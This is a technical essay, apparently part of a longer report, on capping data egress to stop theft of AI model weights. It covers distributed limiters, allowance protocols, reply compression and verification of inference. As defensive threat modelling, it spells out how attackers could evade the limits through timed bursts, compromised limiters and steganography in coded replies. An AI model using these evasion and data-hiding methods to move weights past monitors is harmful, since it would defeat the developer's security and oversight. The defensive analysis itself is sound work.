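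The cap also takes away capacity that the developer would sometimes want. If demand rises by more than about half, the example's two links are full and someone has to install a third. Engineers would also have to examine the 250 GB shard from a faulty host inside the boundary, because copying it out would use the boundary's entire capacity for nearly three hours.

An aggregate egress limit interferes most with training across several sites. In the usual method, each site works on different data and the sites regularly exchange *gradients*, which contain one correction for each weight. Without compression, the gradients are therefore about as large as the model. At 200 Mbit/s, sending one set for the 2 TB model would take 22 hours, but training normally needs an exchange every few seconds or minutes.

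Choosing a better cap doesn't solve this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting bandwidth to prevent training across separate groups of chips. It suggests that a delay of ten hours per exchange may be enough to discourage such training, whereas weights that a thief could take in ten hours would not be secure. A cap that protects the weights is therefore far too tight for ordinary training between sites, unless the developer can compress gradients much more than a thief can compress weights.

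The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts this consequence. It requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, while acknowledging that this may make distributed training infeasible. Its one suggestion, which it labels speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media. For the example model, a daily 2 TB disk would carry as much data as a link running constantly at 185 Mbit/s.

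A developer could instead treat two sites as one protected area, connecting them with a fast encrypted link and capping only what leaves the pair. Thiergart and her co-authors are unsure whether even several encryption devices in series could protect such a link over a long distance against a state attacker, and they ask for evidence either way. Until someone shows that this would work, a developer who wants this level of protection has to train each model at one site.

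## Keeping one total with many limiters

A site with several exits needs a limiter at each one, and the limiters' combined traffic must stay within a single budget. Suppose the example cluster must still stay under 200 Mbit/s in total, as it did on the single cable, but each of the 800 hosts now has its own limiter, for instance on its switch port. Allowing the full 200 Mbit/s at every limiter would let out up to 160 Gbit/s, while equal shares of 250 kbit/s would slow busy hosts and leave capacity unused on others. Raghavan and colleagues describe the same problem with ten hosting centres.

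Limiters that communicate can do better. They can share counts of what has already left, which lets them adapt quickly to demand, but the counts are always slightly out of date. They can instead trade permission to send before anything leaves, which keeps the total exact but can leave unused permission with limiters that don't need it.

### Sharing counts

Raghavan and colleagues built limiters that share their traffic counts. Each limiter measures its local traffic over a short interval, such as 50 milliseconds, and smooths the measurements with a moving average. It then sends this average to a few randomly chosen limiters, which combine it with their own estimates and pass the result on. This method, called *gossip*, takes far fewer messages than having every limiter send its average to every other. Raghavan and colleagues tried three ways of turning the shared figures into a limit.

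In the *global token bucket*, every limiter has a bucket that refills at the whole system's full rate limit. The limiter removes permits for bytes that arrive locally, and also at the rate the other limiters last reported. If the total limit is 10 Mbit/s and the others report 7, permits for about 3 Mbit/s remain for local traffic. The bucket keeps draining at the reported rate until a new report arrives, so an old report produces a wrong limit.

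*Global random drop* uses no bucket. Each limiter adds up the latest estimates of the traffic arriving at all limiters. If the sum exceeds the limit, it drops each packet with probability

(demand − limit) / demand.

When total demand is 15 Mbit/s and the limit is 10 Mbit/s, every limiter drops a third of its packets, so on average 10 Mbit/s gets through.

*Flow proportional share* gives each limiter an ordinary token bucket and keeps adjusting its rate. It relies on TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, which speeds up until packets go missing and then slows down. Connections (or *flows*) that compete at one limiter therefore end up with roughly equal rates. In every interval, each limiter goes through these steps:

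1. If local traffic has reached the local limit, the limiter divides that limit by the rate of its fastest flow. The result is its *weight*, which is roughly the number of flows that could use more bandwidth.
2. If local traffic is below the local limit, the limiter picks the weight that will make its new limit equal to its current traffic.
3. The limiter divides its weight by the sum of all weights and multiplies the result by the global limit. This is its new local limit.
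4. It sends its weight to other limiters.

Suppose two limiters share 10 Mbit/s and start with 5 each. One carries three flows of 1.67 Mbit/s, so its weight is 3, and the other carries seven flows of 0.71 Mbit/s, so its weight is 7. Their new limits are 3 and 7 Mbit/s, so all ten flows run at 1 Mbit/s.

The local limits add up to the global limit only if all the limiters use the same weights. If ten more flows arrive at the limiter with three, its weight rises to 13 and its limit to 6.5 Mbit/s. The other limiter keeps its 7 Mbit/s until it receives the news, so for a moment the two allow 13.5 Mbit/s. (In practice, smoothing would spread the change over several intervals.)

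### How well the counts hold the total

Raghavan and colleagues tested this split of three and seven flows with a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds between the limiters. All three algorithms kept the total at about 10 Mbit/s when measured over whole seconds. Over tenths of a second, only flow proportional share was as steady as a single central bucket, while the other two let traffic through in bursts. The global token bucket also gave nearly all the capacity to the limiter with seven flows, which is a problem for customers but doesn't affect how much a thief can take.

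The algorithms' results differed more as the number of limiters grew. In a test with up to 490 limiters sharing a 50 Mbit/s limit, global random drop failed to keep the total within the limit when there were more than 50 limiters, and more gossip didn't help. Flow proportional share kept the total within the limit all the way to 490 limiters, the most the available equipment allowed. Late messages affect it less because the number of flows at a limiter changes more slowly than the packet arrival rate.

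Each limiter sent three 48-byte messages 20 times a second, which used 23 kbit/s of bandwidth. For 490 limiters this comes to 11 Mbit/s, more than a fifth of the traffic they were limiting. (The paper puts the overhead in this test at under 3 percent, apparently because it counts bytes as bits.) For 800 limiters the figure would be 18 Mbit/s, which is trivial if the messages stay on the cluster's internal network.

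In 2026 Torre, Chang and Wang repeated the ten-flow test at Stanford with their own code and reported the results in *Distributed Rate Limiter*. Under global random drop, which gave them the most trouble, the total peaked near 20 Mbit/s, twice the limit, and did not settle close to 10. They concluded that the limiters were dropping packets too late, because the reports took time to arrive and the moving average added further delay. They added more smoothing, started dropping at 90 percent of the limit whenever traffic was rising, and dropped 50 percent more than the formula called for. After these changes the total was still slightly over the limit, at about 10.4 Mbit/s. Flow proportional share settled at 6.2 and 3.6 Mbit/s, a total just under the limit.

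A developer could allow for a 4 percent error by setting the limit slightly lower. But neither study tested an attacker. Every sender used TCP and slowed down when packets were dropped, which a thief's program doesn't have to do. An attacker could also exploit the way flow proportional share measures demand by splitting the stolen data into thousands of low-rate connections. This would raise the weight of the limiters on compromised hosts and take capacity from customers elsewhere, though it wouldn't raise the total.

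### Uber's limiter

Companies run similar systems on a much larger scale. Jiang, Gutal and Sheth (2026), in *Uber’s Rate Limiting System*, describe one that handles about 80 million requests a second across more than 1,100 of the company's internal services. It counts requests rather than bytes and has three tiers:

- *Clients*, which are part of the proxies that relay requests between services, count the requests on each host and drop some when instructed to.
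- *Aggregators* add up the counts for each zone.
- *Controllers* combine the zones into regional and global totals, compare these with the limits and send back the share of requests to drop.

The formula for that share is the same as in global random drop. If a service sends 1.5 times its limit, the clients drop a third of its requests.

Uber first used token buckets in the proxies but abandoned them because hosts with uneven traffic ran out of permits and dropped requests even when the global total was below its limit. The engineers also rejected a central counter updated on every request, because it would have added too much delay and needed hundreds of database clusters. Their final design makes all decisions from the combined counts, so enforcement can lag traffic by two to three seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that this rarely matters except when a caller sends "a very short, extremely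 high burst of traffic". A thief would try this kind of burst, which is rare in normal business.

### How much leaves before the count arrives

Let *N* be the number of hosts, *s* the most that each can send per second, and *d* the delay between a byte's departure and the moment when the limiters act on it. The delay includes the measuring interval, any smoothing, the messages and the time to apply a new limit. When the true total reaches the budget, the counts still show room for another *d* seconds. The hosts can therefore exceed the budget by up to

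N × s × d.

If the 800 hosts have 100 Gbit/s links and nothing else slows them down, each can send 12.5 GB a second. Together they can send 10 TB during a one-second delay, five times the size of the model. The delay would have to be under 20 milliseconds to keep the overshoot below RAND's effective size of a tenth of the model. Gossip is much slower. Torre and colleagues estimate that 1,000 limiters would need about ten rounds of 100 milliseconds each, or roughly a second, to agree on a total.

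A local cap makes the delay almost harmless. If each host can send at most 1 Mbit/s, a one-second delay lets out 100 MB, or 0.005 percent of the model, and Uber's three-second delay would let out 300 MB. If the local cap is a token bucket with a depth of 1 MB, full buckets can add another 800 MB. A total that relies on delayed counts therefore needs per-host limits as well. A narrow shared link would also help, but a site with many exits may not have one.

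How often the attacker can repeat the overshoot depends on how long the limiters count past traffic. If they keep a running total for the day, the excess stays in the total, and they block further traffic until the next day. If they count only recent traffic, the attacker can use the delay repeatedly.

Suppose the limiters use the random-drop formula with a lag of exactly three seconds and no smoothing. The attacker sends from all 800 hosts for three seconds, stops for three seconds and repeats. During each burst, the limiters act on reports from the quiet period, when the total was below 200 Mbit/s, so they drop nothing. With caps of 1 Mbit/s per host, the cluster sends 800 Mbit/s half of the time, an average of 400 Mbit/s. That is twice the limit, so 2 TB leaves in about 11 hours instead of 22.

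The attack would be fairly conspicuous, because in the quiet periods the limiters would act on reports of 800 Mbit/s and drop three quarters of the customers' traffic. Smoothing would make the attack less effective, but it's simpler to also keep a running total, which limits the damage whatever the attacker's timing.

### Moving capacity between neighbours

Stanojević and Shorten (2008), in *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, objected that nobody could predict how Raghavan and colleagues' algorithms would behave. They designed two alternatives whose behaviour they could prove. In the simpler one, called C3P, the *N* limiters start with equal shares of the total capacity *C*. Each limiter compares the fraction of packets it drops with the fractions at a few neighbours, and capacity moves towards whichever limiter drops more:

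Cᵢ ← Cᵢ + η × (sum of pᵢ − pⱼ over all neighbours j).

Here *Cᵢ* is the capacity of limiter *i*, *pᵢ* is the fraction of packets it drops, and η sets how much capacity moves at once. With the paper's setting of η = 200 kbit/s, a limiter that drops 6 percent of its packets gains 8 kbit/s of capacity from a neighbour that drops 2 percent.

They proved that if η is small enough, the limiters all end up dropping the same fraction of packets, as a single shared limiter would. They also proved that the capacities always add up to *C*, because each limiter gains only what its neighbour loses. The second result is the important one for limiting theft, since it holds even while the capacities are still far from their final values.

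In simulations with ten limiters and a total of 40 Mbit/s, C3P averaged 39.98 Mbit/s, compared with 38.66 for flow proportional share and 35.68 for global random drop. It exchanged messages only every two seconds, but it took a couple of minutes to adapt to a given traffic pattern.

However, the proof treats each exchange between neighbours as a single step. In a real network, one limiter could raise its capacity before the other has lowered its own, making the total temporarily too high. Stanojević and Shorten note that the messages need extra information so that a lost packet neither creates nor destroys capacity. They don't work out the details, but database researchers had already solved this problem.

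### Allowances that only move when unspent

The solution came from databases that track quantities such as warehouse stock and bank balances. Databases usually lock a record while one transaction changes it, which stops two clerks from selling the same item but makes everyone else wait. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed setting aside only the quantity that a transaction might need and leaving the rest available. The system then guarantees that the transaction can use that quantity later, whatever other transactions do.

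O'Neil's example is a company doing business on several continents over unreliable communication lines. It moves the money for a deal into a separate escrow account and keeps using the rest of its funds. If a revolution or a hurricane cuts off one of the sites, only the money in escrow is in doubt.

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) applies a similar idea to data stored in different places. In one of its examples, two military bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base has a minimum of 50, it can send away 30 without consulting the other. If one base needs to send away 40, it asks the other to raise its minimum to 60, and lowers its own to 40 only after receiving confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, the minimums add up to 110, which is stricter than necessary but safe.

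The same rule works for outbound data. The developer divides the budget into *allowances*, one for each limiter. Each limiter forwards data until it has used up its allowance. It can transfer only the unused part to another limiter, and it must reduce its own allowance before it sends the message that increases the other's.

Take a site with three exits and a budget of 2,160 GB a day, which is what a steady 200 Mbit/s adds up to. Exit A has nearly used up its share and requests 200 GB from exit B:

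| | A: sent / allowance | B: sent / allowance | C: sent / allowance | Sum of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 700 / 720 GB | 200 / 720 GB | 100 / 720 GB | 2,160 GB |
| B has reduced its allowance, message on its way | 700 / 720 GB | 200 / 520 GB | 100 / 720 GB | 1,960 GB |
| A has received the message | 700 / 920 GB | 200 / 520 GB | 100 / 720 GB | 2,160 GB |

If the message is slow, the site stays in the middle row for longer. If it never arrives, the site stays there for the rest of the day and can send 200 GB less than the budget allows.

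To see that this always works, let *uᵢ* be the amount limiter *i* has sent, *aᵢ* its allowance and *B* the budget. Then

u₁ + … + u_N ≤ a₁ + … + a_N ≤ B.

The left inequality holds because no limiter sends more than its allowance or gives away allowance it has already spent. The right inequality holds at the start, and transfers preserve it because the sum falls when the giver reduces its allowance and later rises by at most the same amount. Neither inequality contains the delay *d*, so there is no overshoot to calculate.

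Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina proved the equivalent result for their protocol without assuming that messages arrive on time, in order or at all. But their proof matches each increase to one earlier decrease, so it doesn't cover a message that arrives twice. An attacker who recorded and replayed a transfer message would add allowance that no other limiter had given up. Limiters that use this protocol should number and authenticate their messages.

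A later design makes repeated messages harmless. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the *bounded counter*, a shared number that can't cross a set limit. Each copy of the counter keeps a table of how much every copy has transferred to each of the others in total, and how much each has spent. When two copies exchange tables, they keep the larger value in every cell. These values never decrease, so receiving the same table twice changes nothing.

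They tested the bounded counter in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Ordinary counters that the data centres updated independently exceeded their limit, more often as the number of clients grew, but the bounded counters never did. A typical operation on a bounded counter took 4 to 8 milliseconds, whereas a strict central counter took about 170 milliseconds for clients in two of the three regions.

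The table needs a cell for every pair of copies. Three data centres need only nine cells, but 800 limiters would need 640,000, or about 5 MB at 8 bytes each. Balegas and colleagues have a version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of copies. A developer could also give allowances to a few switches instead of every host.

If the budget resets daily, each transfer of allowance between limiters should carry the date and expire with it. Otherwise, suppose B transfers 200 GB of its allowance to A just before midnight and the message reaches A just after. Both have already received their new allowances for the day, so A would have 920 GB and B 720 GB, and the day's total would be 200 GB too high. The limiters' clocks also need protection, because an attacker who could move a clock forward by a day would obtain a fresh allowance.

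### Allowance in the wrong place

Dividing a budget among limiters keeps the total exact, but one limiter can run out while others still have plenty. In the example cluster, an equal division of 2,160 GB gives each host 2.7 GB a day, compared with its normal output of 1.73 GB. A host with twice its normal traffic would use up its allowance in less than 19 hours, while the cluster as a whole would leave about 780 GB unused that day.

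Raghavan and colleagues showed the effect with ten sites across North America that shared 5 Mbit/s. When demand moved to four of the sites, fixed equal shares limited those four to a combined 2 Mbit/s, while flow proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbit/s. Flow proportional share also occasionally exceeded the limit, which cannot happen with fixed shares.

A fixed split causes delays even if it matches average demand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Distributed Rate Limiting on Load Distribution*, studied a messaging service whose token buckets hold messages until permits arrive. They proved that dividing one bucket into several with the same total rate and depth never reduces the messages' combined waiting time. If messages arrive independently at random, dividing a bucket into *k* equal parts multiplies the average wait by at least *k*, because each small bucket refills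 *k* times more slowly and is more likely to be empty.

For 800 equal buckets, an average wait of 10 microseconds would therefore become at least 8 milliseconds, which customers wouldn't notice. But an average wait of 1 millisecond would become at least 800 milliseconds, which they would. Li and colleagues advise splitting a limit among as few servers as possible. This also helps security, because there are fewer limiters to protect.

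Transfers recover most of the unused allowance. In one of Balegas and colleagues' tests, five clients used up a counter of 6,000 units. Most operations stayed fast because the copies regularly evened out their allowances in the background. A few had to wait for a transfer, and these waits became more frequent as the last units ran out. An egress budget would probably behave the same way, with few delays for most of the day and more as the total approaches its limit.

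The developer could also hold back a reserve. If each host started the day with 2 GB, 560 GB would remain for hosts that run short. The developer could allocate this reserve according to what the traffic is for. *BwE*, by Kumar, Jain and colleagues, describes how Google divides the capacity of its long-distance network by priority and by the value of additional bandwidth. A service's first 10 Gbit/s may have the highest priority, for example, and anything beyond that a much lower one. A model developer could similarly put customers' answers ahead of log files. But an attacker who can label stolen data as customers' answers would get the same priority, so the labels should never affect the size of the total.

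Allowance can also get stuck in a limiter that fails. Stanojević and Shorten suggest that each limiter choose a neighbour to take over its capacity if it stops responding. This is risky for an egress budget, because the unresponsive limiter may still be forwarding data, and both limiters would then spend the same allowance. The neighbour should take over only the unspent allowance, and only after someone has physically disconnected the unresponsive limiter. If the unspent amount is unknown, the safe choice is to treat the whole allowance as spent, which for one host in 800 is 0.125% of the day's budget.

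### When limiters lose contact

If Uber's clients lose contact with the controllers, they let all traffic through, which is called *failing open*. This makes sense for Uber because its limiter exists to prevent overload and would otherwise cause outages itself. But if a security cap failed open, an attacker could remove the limit by blocking the control messages. An egress limiter therefore has to *fail closed*, which means that losing contact must never allow more data out.

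Limiters that share counts can together allow too much traffic when they lose contact. If all 800 stopped receiving reports and each counted the others' traffic as zero, each would allow the full 200 Mbit/s, and without local caps the whole model could be stolen in 100 seconds. Raghavan and colleagues identify this problem and propose that each limiter lower the global limit by 1/*N* for every peer it can no longer reach, where *N* is the number of limiters. A limiter that has lost contact with all the others then allows only its equal share.

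In the example that share is 250 kbit/s, more than a host's normal 160 kbit/s, so the limiters can fail closed without stopping the service, and most customers would notice little. The limiters must detect the loss of contact quickly, though, because the overshoot formula applies until they do.

With allowances, a limiter that loses contact needs no special rule. It keeps forwarding data until its allowance is gone, then blocks. Balegas and colleagues' counters do the same when the network splits, and both sides continue to use what they hold. In the example, 2.7 GB covers a normal day's traffic, so the developer has until midnight to repair the connection before most hosts are affected. The limiter must not restore its own allowance at midnight if other limiters could have inherited it.

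Failing closed gives an attacker a way to disrupt the service. Someone who can't steal the weights might still cut the limiters off from one another and wait for the busiest hosts to use up their allowance. The developer may then be tempted to switch the limits off. It would be safer to decide in advance who can approve extra allowance, and how much.

### False reports

All of these methods assume that the limiters work as designed. Balegas and colleagues allow for copies that crash but not for copies that send false information, and Raghavan and colleagues leave hostile conditions to future work. An attacker who takes over a limiter can make it act harmfully and send misleading information.

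A compromised limiter can report that nothing is leaving while it forwards stolen data at full speed. The other limiters then continue to share the whole budget, and the counted total looks normal. If *s* is the maximum rate in bytes a second through each limiter, *k* compromised limiters can add up to *k·s* to the permitted total. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would keep *s* small, but only if separate hardware enforces it, because an attacker who controls a limiter also controls any cap that the limiter itself enforces.

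False reports that are too high can also do harm. Under global random drop, a single false report of 10 Gbit/s would make the other limiters drop 98 percent of their traffic. Under flow proportional share, a compromised limiter could claim an enormous weight and take nearly all the capacity. Neither false report would raise the total if the limiters enforced their limits correctly, but both could bring the service down.

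A compromised limiter can also give away allowance it doesn't have, which would let the honest limiters exceed the budget undetected. The honest limiters could check the shared table and reject any transfer that the giver's recorded balance doesn't cover. But the compromised limiter could send each of them a different table and transfer the same 2.7 GB to all 799. Every transfer would look valid until the recipients compared tables, and by then they could have sent an extra 2.16 TB, slightly more than the whole model.

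Fixed allowances rule out this fraud but cause the delays described above. Alternatively, a single ledger on a well-protected machine could approve every transfer, so that no limiter can promise the same allowance twice. If the ledger fails, transfers stop, but the limiters can still use the allowance they have. The ledger is an attractive target because whoever controls it can create allowance at will, so each limiter should also have a fixed maximum that no transfer can raise. With a maximum of 5 GB a day for each of the 800 limiters, even a compromised ledger couldn't release more than 4 TB a day. That is enough for two copies of the model, so the maximum only slows the theft until staff discover the problem.

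The reports also have to come from the limiters, not the hosts, because an attacker may control the hosts. Uber's clients count requests on each host, which is enough to prevent overload but not theft.

An independent count is the best check on whether a limiter's reports are accurate. If all the traffic eventually passes through one cable, staff can compare the sum of the limiters' reports with the reading from a passive counter there. Otherwise, each exit needs a second counter. Even accurate counts differ slightly, so an attacker could still hide a slow leak within that difference.

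One flaw may compromise all 800 network cards if they run the same firmware, as it may with hosts that start from the same image. A developer who can route traffic through three or four exits can afford to buy the limiters for those exits from different suppliers, though a single compromised exit would carry a much larger share of the traffic than a single compromised card would.

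## How large the total budget has to be

An aggregate budget has to be at least as large as the output customers pay for, or some customers will be turned away, no matter how many limiters share the budget. In the example cluster, that output is 1.38 TB a day, and a budget that size would let an attacker steal the model in a day and a half. The developer therefore has to shrink the legitimate output before lowering the budget. If each token took 1 bit instead of 32, the same replies would total 43 GB a day, and stealing the model would take 46 days.

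### Legitimate output against model size

A lifetime budget can stop theft altogether only if all the replies a model produces over its lifetime take up less space than its weights. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2024, argued that this was plausible for a developer's best model. The argument starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for spending a fixed training budget, under which a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who expected a model to handle vastly more tokens in service than it trained on would do better to spend more on training a better model. Greenblatt therefore guessed that lifetime use would exceed the training data by a factor of 10 or 100 at most, and might fall below it.

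The post also considers a hypothetical GPT-6. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4 is about 1 TB when compressed and that each generation is ten times larger, which makes GPT-6 100 TB. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

By 2026, usage had exceeded that yardstick. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company's products process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. If a tenth of those tokens are replies, Google's models together produce as much text as the eight billion books every two and a half months. Published model sizes are far below 100 TB. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 3.2 TB at 16 bits each.

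Google's total covers many models, but a budget protects one at a time. Figures for single models come from OpenRouter, a broker through which developers reach models from many companies. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The table covers three models whose sizes are public. The Nemotron figures are from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December. The figures for the other two are from early August and appear in the Chinese outlet Jiemian News's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* ("Over 7 trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash tops the world in weekly use").

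| Model | Parameters | Tokens in one week | Tokens per parameter per week | Reply tokens per parameter in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 4.56 trillion | 8.3 | 22 |
| Tencent's Hy3 | 295 billion | 5.01 trillion | 17 | 44 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | over 1 trillion | 5.1 trillion | about 5 | about 13 |

OpenRouter's token counts include both prompts and replies, as do those in the usage study *State of AI* (2026). The last column assumes that a tenth of the tokens are replies and that usage stays level for 26 weeks. Both assumptions are rough. Usage of MiMo-V2.5, for example, had fallen by half in one week.

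Through one broker alone, these models produce roughly as many reply tokens in six months as they would train on under Chinchilla scaling, and they have other users too. The upper end of Greenblatt's range, 100 times the training data, still looks safe, but the optimistic end doesn't, at least for popular models. The comparison is also worse in bytes than in tokens. Nemotron's 22 tokens per parameter make 88 bytes of plain text, while each parameter takes up 2 bytes or fewer.

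Greenblatt warned that the argument would be weaker for cheap models, which developers train for high-volume use. OpenRouter's rankings are consistent with this. In one week, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from a line built for cheap and fast service, processed 77.8 trillion tokens on the platform, and Claude Opus 5.5 processed 9.82 trillion.

All three models in the table have public weights, so they don't need protection from theft. Outsiders know neither the size nor the total output of the closed models that a budget would protect, so only the developers can do this calculation properly for now. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call for operating metrics that Anthropic's October IPO filing leaves out.

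The hypothetical cluster is somewhat busier than the models in the table. It generates 126 trillion tokens a year, which take up 252 times as much space as the model when stored as plain text.

### Sending less

The easiest way to reduce outgoing traffic is to leave out the prompts, which are far longer than the replies, especially when a customer attaches long documents. In Redwood Research's design, the outer data centre gives each request a number, keeps the prompt and passes a copy inwards. The reply comes back with only that number attached. If replies are a tenth of all tokens, returning the whole conversation each time would send ten times as much.

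Text that no customer reads can also stay in the inner data centre. This includes thinking tokens and the rejected answers in best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers and a selection step keeps one. Greenblatt would send out only the chosen answer and store the rest for later inspection. AI agents also produce many intermediate results, but later requests may refer back to them, so the inner data centre has to store each result under its own number. Very heavy users could work on servers next to the data centre, as Redwood Research's approved researchers would, and take out only the results.

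What remains is the text of the replies, and here the largest saving comes from a second, weaker model. Both data centres hold a copy of it, and it should be one whose theft wouldn't matter much. The method is *arithmetic coding*, which spends few bits on a token that the weaker model expected and many on a surprise. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* costs

−log₂ *p* bits.

A token with a probability of 90 percent costs 0.15 bits, one with 50 percent costs 1 bit, and one with 0.1 percent costs 10 bits. A reply travels as follows:

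1. The outer data centre sends the prompt inwards, together with a random seed if the model is to choose its words partly at random.
2. The strong model writes the reply.
3. The inner copy of the weaker model predicts each token of the reply in turn, and the coder turns the actual tokens into bits.
4. The bits cross the boundary.
5. The outer copy of the weaker model makes the same predictions, so the decoder can recover the exact reply and send it to the customer.

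The developer can train the weaker model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong one to write shorter replies and avoid needlessly unpredictable wording. Greenblatt thought a hundredfold reduction, to about 0.1 bits per token, was plausible, but was "radically uncertain".

Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post with Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes. Roger trained a larger model on a public set of instructions and answers, trained a smaller one on the larger one's replies, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new replies. The result was below 1 bit per token. It fell as both models grew with the size gap between them held fixed, but 0.1 bits looked out of reach without further measures. The larger model always chose its most likely token, which makes replies easier to predict than usual.

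In April 2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reported compression tests on a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, compressed replies to 18 percent of their original size, counting an uncompressed token as about 15 bits. Small add-ons trained on particular topics halved this to 9 percent, or about 1.35 bits per token. The system has to choose an add-on before it sees the reply, and choosing from the prompt alone gave 10 percent. Mistral was not trained to imitate a particular strong model, so a developer who followed Greenblatt's plan would probably compress replies further.

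The same paper also tried changing the replies. Claude Opus solved competition mathematics problems and then rewrote each solution as briefly as it could. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, though denser and so harder to predict, and after coding they came to 3.9 percent of the original size. Picking the most compressible of several answers cost at most a few percentage points of accuracy. On the example cluster, these rates would give:

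| How replies leave | Bits per token of the original reply | Volume a day | Time to send 2 TB | One year's replies, in copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 1.38 TB | 35 hours | 252 |
| Coded with Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 117 GB | 17 days | 21 |
| Coded with topic add-ons | 1.35 | 58 GB | 34 days | 11 |
| Coded at 1 bit | 1 | 43 GB | 46 days | 8 |
| Rewritten briefly, then coded | 0.59 | 25 GB | 79 days | 5 |
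| Greenblatt's optimistic case | 0.1 | 4.3 GB | 463 days | 0.8 |

A year of service fits into a lifetime budget smaller than the model only in the last row, and no experiment has achieved that row's figures while delivering full replies.

A more radical method in the same paper replaces the strong model's reply with ten yes-or-no answers. A small model outside the boundary writes its own reply, then generates ten questions about it for the strong model. The strong model can work out these questions itself, so only its answers have to cross the boundary, at 1 bit each. For 500-token replies, that is 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, the example cluster would send less than 1 GB a day, and stealing the weights would take over six years.

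The drawback is lower answer quality. The tests used Claude Haiku as the small model and Opus as the strong one. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, the ten answers let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent of the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent of the harder ones. Much of that improvement didn't come from Opus, since Haiku did almost as well on most of the sets when it answered its own questions. It scored 19 percent instead of 23 on school mathematics, and 6.5 instead of 7.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Opus was also given the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have in service. Raising the number of questions to 100 helped little. A customer who pays for the strong model would mostly get the small one. The paper suggests reserving such tight limits for the most dangerous models, which makes more sense than using them for everyone.

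Coding requires both copies of the weaker model to produce exactly the same probabilities. Tiny rounding differences between machines can make the rest of a reply undecodable, so the developer would need matching hardware and software on both sides, and some budget for resending failed replies.

Message headers can also cancel out the savings when replies are streamed. Greenblatt proposes putting ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into each message, which comes to only 128 bits of content at 0.1 bits per token. Standard internet headers add at least 320 bits to every message, so the cluster would send 1 Mbit/s of headers to carry 0.4 Mbit/s of replies. Greenblatt would therefore write a new protocol with 8-bit or 16-bit identifiers.

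### How much of the budget a thief can use

The times so far assume that the attacker fills the whole channel with weights. In general,

T = M / (B × f),

where *M* is the size of the model, *B* is the budget per day and *f* is the *usable fraction*, the share of permitted outbound data that an attacker can turn to carrying weights. *M* should again be the smallest useful copy. Brown and colleagues think attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, and even a factor of 16 would cut the 46 days to under three.

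Compressing replies doesn't lower *f* and may raise it. An arithmetic decoder turns almost any string of bits into text that is plausible under the weaker model. An attacker could encrypt a piece of the weights, so that it looks random, and send it in place of a coded reply. The attacker's customer account would then receive fluent text, which a filter for odd-sounding text wouldn't catch. The attacker could recover the bits by encoding that text again with a copy of the weaker model.

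The attacker needs many replies for this, however. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could fake a large share of a service's traffic for long without detection. The attacker would otherwise have to hide data in replies to real customers, who complain if the answers get worse. Greenblatt also suggests paraphrasing replies on the way out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that hidden messages can use nearly all the randomness in a text that arrives unaltered, but that schemes designed to survive rewording carry only about 1 bit for every 128 bits of randomness. Paraphrasing could therefore bring *f* below 1 percent if the attacker hasn't compromised the paraphraser. It would be a poor idea for code or legal drafting, where the exact wording matters.

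Rinberg and colleagues get a similar reduction by recomputing some of the replies to check them, without altering any. A model chooses each token at random from a list of probabilities, using random numbers generated from a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, it should choose the same tokens again. The gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. The server can process a whole reply in one pass and compute which token the model should have chosen at every position, which is at least three times faster than generating the reply again.

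Honest runs don't match perfectly, because accelerators round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. In the experiments, the check would accept more than one token at about 2 percent of positions. An attacker can hide data only at these positions, where a choice between two acceptable tokens conveys 1 bit. Adding up the bits from these choices gives the most data that any method could hide, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

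Rinberg and colleagues calculated the ceiling for four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. Their check also classifies doubtful tokens by how the model ranked them. A token among the model's top eight choices counts as suspicious and could convey 3 bits, while a lower-ranked one counts as dangerous and could convey about 17. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the usable fraction was below 0.5 percent. The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. At 0.5 percent, the example cluster's plain text could carry 6.9 GB of stolen data a day, and the theft would take 289 days instead of a day and a half.

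It is tempting to multiply this 200-fold gain by the gain from compression, which would turn 46 days into 25 years. That would be wrong. The ceiling concerns the choice of tokens, and compression doesn't change how many tokens there are. If a freely chosen token carries about 17 bits, 0.5 percent is roughly 0.09 bits per token. Once the developer has squeezed each token to 1 bit, those 0.09 bits make up 9 percent of the traffic. The attacker gets 3.7 GB a day, and the theft takes about 540 days. (The plain-text figure is lower because 4 bytes are 32 bits, nearly twice what the choice of a token can convey.)

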